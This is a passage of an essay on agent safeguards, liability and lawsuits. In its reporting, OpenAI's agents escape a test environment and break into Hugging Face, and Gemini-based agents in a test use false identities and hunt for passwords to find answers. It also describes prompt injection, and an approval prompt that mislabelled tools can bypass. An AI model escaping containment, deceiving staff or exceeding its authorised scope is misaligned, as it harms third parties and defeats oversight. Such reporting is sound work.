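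The comparison with Challenger is imperfect because NASA had a design standard that the damaged seals plainly failed to meet. Nobody has set a comparable standard for how often an assistant may obey a stranger, so it is harder to say when a company has departed from safe practice. Some companies also loosened limits after making real progress. Anthropic, for example, published error rates for auto mode months before making it the default. Rehberger's criticism applies best to companies that remove a check without first measuring how much harm it prevented.

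### Products released with a warning

In September 2025 OpenAI added a developer mode to ChatGPT that let users connect any MCP server and use all its tools, including ones that changed data. Until then, connectors that users added themselves could only search for and retrieve information. In its documentation, OpenAI called the new mode "powerful but dangerous" and warned of prompt injection, mistakes that could destroy data, and malicious servers.

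Users had to switch developer mode on, and ChatGPT asked for approval before taking an action that changed something. But it relied on a label from the tool's author to recognise a read-only tool, so a dishonest author could mislabel a tool and avoid the approval prompt. OpenAI loosened this limit while naming the unsolved problems, which supports the argument. However, it aimed the mode at developers who understood the risks, and a limited release can help a company find faults before it offers a feature to everyone.

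ChatGPT Atlas had a much wider audience. The day after its launch in October 2025, OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, called prompt injection an unsolved security problem. In December, OpenAI wrote that the problem was unlikely ever to be fully solved, and compared it to scams on the web. The company kept Atlas available and continued to train its model against new attacks.

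OpenAI's comparison has some merit. People still use email although nobody has eliminated phishing, and a ban on products with unsolved security problems would cover almost all software. It is harder to decide how much risk is acceptable for a browser signed in to someone's bank. A company could do so by stating the attack success rate it will tolerate for each kind of access, and withholding that access until its product meets the standard.

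The always-on assistants of 2026 went further because they can act when nobody is watching. Paul reports that around a quarter of the people who set up a Muse account return each day. This shows strong demand, but not that people chose Muse because it had fewer limits, because Meta promoted it heavily to the 3.6 billion users of its other apps. OpenClaw is better evidence that freedom to act attracts users, since it became popular without a large company's promotion and despite being hard to set up. However, many people avoid agents because of privacy worries, so a company can also lose customers by having too few limits.

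### Companies that added limits

A business that buys an assistant may have more to lose than a consumer, and more power to negotiate. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) urges companies to find out what an agent could do once connected to their systems, and how quickly they could stop it. It quotes the engineer Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, who warns that an agent can make one wrong decision and then make things worse with further actions. This advice doesn't show what buyers actually demand. But xAI's response to NewCore suggests that business customers can have some influence, because the off switch arrived eight days after the complaint and was for companies' administrators.

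In February 2026 OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode, an optional setting for people at unusually high risk, such as executives and security staff. It limits ChatGPT to browsing stored copies of web pages, so an attacker can't receive private data through a web address that ChatGPT opens. It also switches off features for which OpenAI can't give a firm guarantee. Administrators choose which connected apps remain available, and an app that can send messages could still leak data if they leave it on.

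OpenAI first offered Lockdown Mode to organisations. The mode shows that a company can offer strict limits without imposing them on everyone, but it protects only the people who use it, and most users cannot easily judge whether they are at high risk.

Criticism can also force a company to change its plans. In May 2024 Microsoft announced Recall, a Windows feature that takes a screenshot every few seconds and makes the text searchable. After security researchers objected, Microsoft postponed the release, made the feature opt-in, and added encryption. Recall reached the public in April 2025. The delay of nearly a year suggests that competitive pressure does not always outweigh security concerns.

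*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) reports that OpenAI abandoned a planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (ETV Bharat, 2026).

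These delays show that companies sometimes accept a large commercial cost. But OpenAI's came after its agents had attacked another company in July, which had already made the danger of weak safeguards clear. The evidence therefore supports only the weaker claim that companies tend to loosen limits while harm is rare or hidden, and tighten them after a serious incident or public criticism.

### Who pays for an assistant's mistakes

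Zuckerberg has dismissed calls for industry-wide safety standards. According to Paul, Zuckerberg argues that companies already have incentives to build safe products because they want to keep customers' trust and avoid legal risk. The strength of these incentives depends partly on who pays when something goes wrong. Muse's terms of service make users responsible for what the agent does. If Muse books a non-refundable stay that nobody asked for, the terms put the loss on the user, which weakens Meta's incentive to prevent it.

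Such terms are an agreement between Meta and the user, so they don't bind a friend who receives a fraudulent message from a hijacked agent. Consumer protection laws, which vary from place to place, may also prevent a company from avoiding all responsibility.

The security technologist Bruce Schneier thinks the company that releases an agent should be responsible for the harm it causes. He told the Daily Caller News Foundation that a dog's owner is responsible when it bites someone, and can't escape blame by saying the dog "went rogue". Meta could reply that the user is the owner, since the person who buys a dog is usually liable for its bites and the breeder is not. But a breeder has no control over a dog after selling it, whereas Meta and xAI can keep changing their agents. xAI's servers started Grok Bot's background checks, and at first the user couldn't turn them off.

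An incident in October 2026 shows how several parties can share control. Google made the model, Gemini 4 Argon, but the testing company Trajectory Labs gave agents built on it an impossible task and often told them never to stop or give up. Some of the agents went to the website of the research group Epoch AI to look for test answers. They used false identities to question staff and searched for passwords, but did not reach any private data.

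The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed in 1970 that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. In the case of Muse's access to notifications, that would be Meta, which could change one default setting for millions of people. Few users would realise that the setting exposed their encrypted messages. A user who was clearly warned and still told an agent to do whatever it takes would have a weaker claim against its maker.

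### California's complaint against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack, in which the company's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Bonta's claim that the attack was the predictable result of a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". This allegation is close to the argument that pressure to make chatbots useful weakens safeguards, but California still has to prove it.

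California makes two legal claims against OpenAI, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. One is that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by making misleading statements about safety. The other is that its testing was a public nuisance, meaning it endangered a considerable number of people and the danger outweighed its social value. The complaint also cites more than 80 cases in which agents escaped OpenAI's control during tests. OpenAI reported these cases itself, and they are not 80 confirmed attacks on other companies.

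California wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose penalties of up to $2,500 per violation on each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would come to at most $200,000 per defendant. The court could count violations differently, but the orders and the loss of profits would probably matter more to a company of OpenAI's size.

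OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the state was singling out one company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He also told the Associated Press that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The case is at an early stage, and no court has ruled on either claim. It concerns OpenAI's tests of its own models, so a victory for California would not directly settle who pays when a customer's assistant leaks their email.

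### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Before Perplexity released its Comet browser, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that the company's AI products could not use Amazon's shop, but Comet's agent shopped there anyway. Perplexity chose not to disclose the agent's activity in the user-agent string, the text a browser sends to identify itself to a website. This made the agent harder to block. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a judge ordered Perplexity to keep the agent off Amazon, but an appeals court suspended the order during the appeal.

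On 4 August the appeals court cancelled the order, and Smith (2026) explains its reasoning in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*. Comet runs on the user's computer, where the agent takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers. The servers return instructions, but only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The federal law applies to a person or company that intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and an agent is neither. The court concluded that the user had accessed Amazon, using the agent as a tool.

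Amazon argued that the agent's actions should count as Perplexity's own because the agent acts autonomously under the direction of Perplexity's servers. Smith acknowledges there is little or no case law on responsibility for AI agents. The Ninth Circuit's decision may give developers some protection from hacking claims, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest* interprets the decision to mean that developers aren't automatically responsible for what their agents do, even when the developers supply instructions.

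The ruling decided only whether Amazon was likely to win under two hacking laws. It did not set a general rule that users are responsible, or decide who should pay if an agent buys the wrong goods or an attacker takes control of it. The federal law also requires intent, so a user who did not mean their agent to visit a forbidden site would have a defence.

The appeals court left its decision in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relied more on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. On 1 December, Eslinger's *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (2026) reported that a judge had dismissed parts of the amended case but allowed claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed.

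Perplexity also faces a proposed class action, filed on 27 November by its own users, who allege that Comet collected their browsing histories even after they had opted out (Kim, 2026, *Perplexity AI Misled Comet Users On Privacy, Suit Says*).

Amazon also began blocking Muse on 20 September, after Meta declined a request to remove Amazon from the product. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amazon's complaints that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods. Amazon has its own shopping agents and wants customers to see its personalised pages, so it has commercial reasons to keep rivals out. It also has a security reason, since Zenity showed that a hijacked agent could change a customer's delivery address.

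### Signal's block on screenshots

An assistant can expose people who never agreed to use it. If one person in a private conversation lets an agent read the screen, the other person's messages may also go to a company's servers. On 20 November 2026, Signal announced that it would restrict screenshots on phones to stop agents from reading chats. The Korea Times' *Signal restricts screenshots to block AI agents from reading messages* (2026) reports that Whittaker called agents built into operating systems an "existential threat" to Signal.

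The protection depends on the device. The table draws on Infosecurity Magazine's *Signal Moves to Block iOS and Android AI Agents From Reading Chats* and Engadget's *Signal now blocks screenshots by default to stymie AI agents*.

| Device | What Signal does | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Android phone | Turns on screen protection when it detects an AI assistant reading the screen | Notifications and files on the phone |
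| iPhone with iOS 27 | Blocks screenshots by default, with a setting called "Block Siri AI" | Files on the phone |
| Mac | Advises users to add Signal to the list of apps that Siri can't use | Screenshots, which Signal can't reliably block |
| Windows 11 | Has blocked screenshots by default since 2025, to keep out Recall | Other ways of reading data on the computer |

The new block would not have stopped Muse from reading Signal messages on Android, because Muse took them from notifications. It also can't protect a message on the other person's phone if that person has turned the protection off. Whittaker acknowledges that the measures are incomplete.

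Users can turn the protection off, but iPhone users who keep it can't take ordinary screenshots of their chats, even if they have never used an agent. Signal wants Apple, Google and Microsoft to give apps a standard way to block agents without also blocking screenshots. Such an option would also stop an agent from reading Signal for users who want it to, unless the app let each user decide. Apple and Google are discussing the request with Signal, which says it is "cautiously optimistic" about some of the companies.
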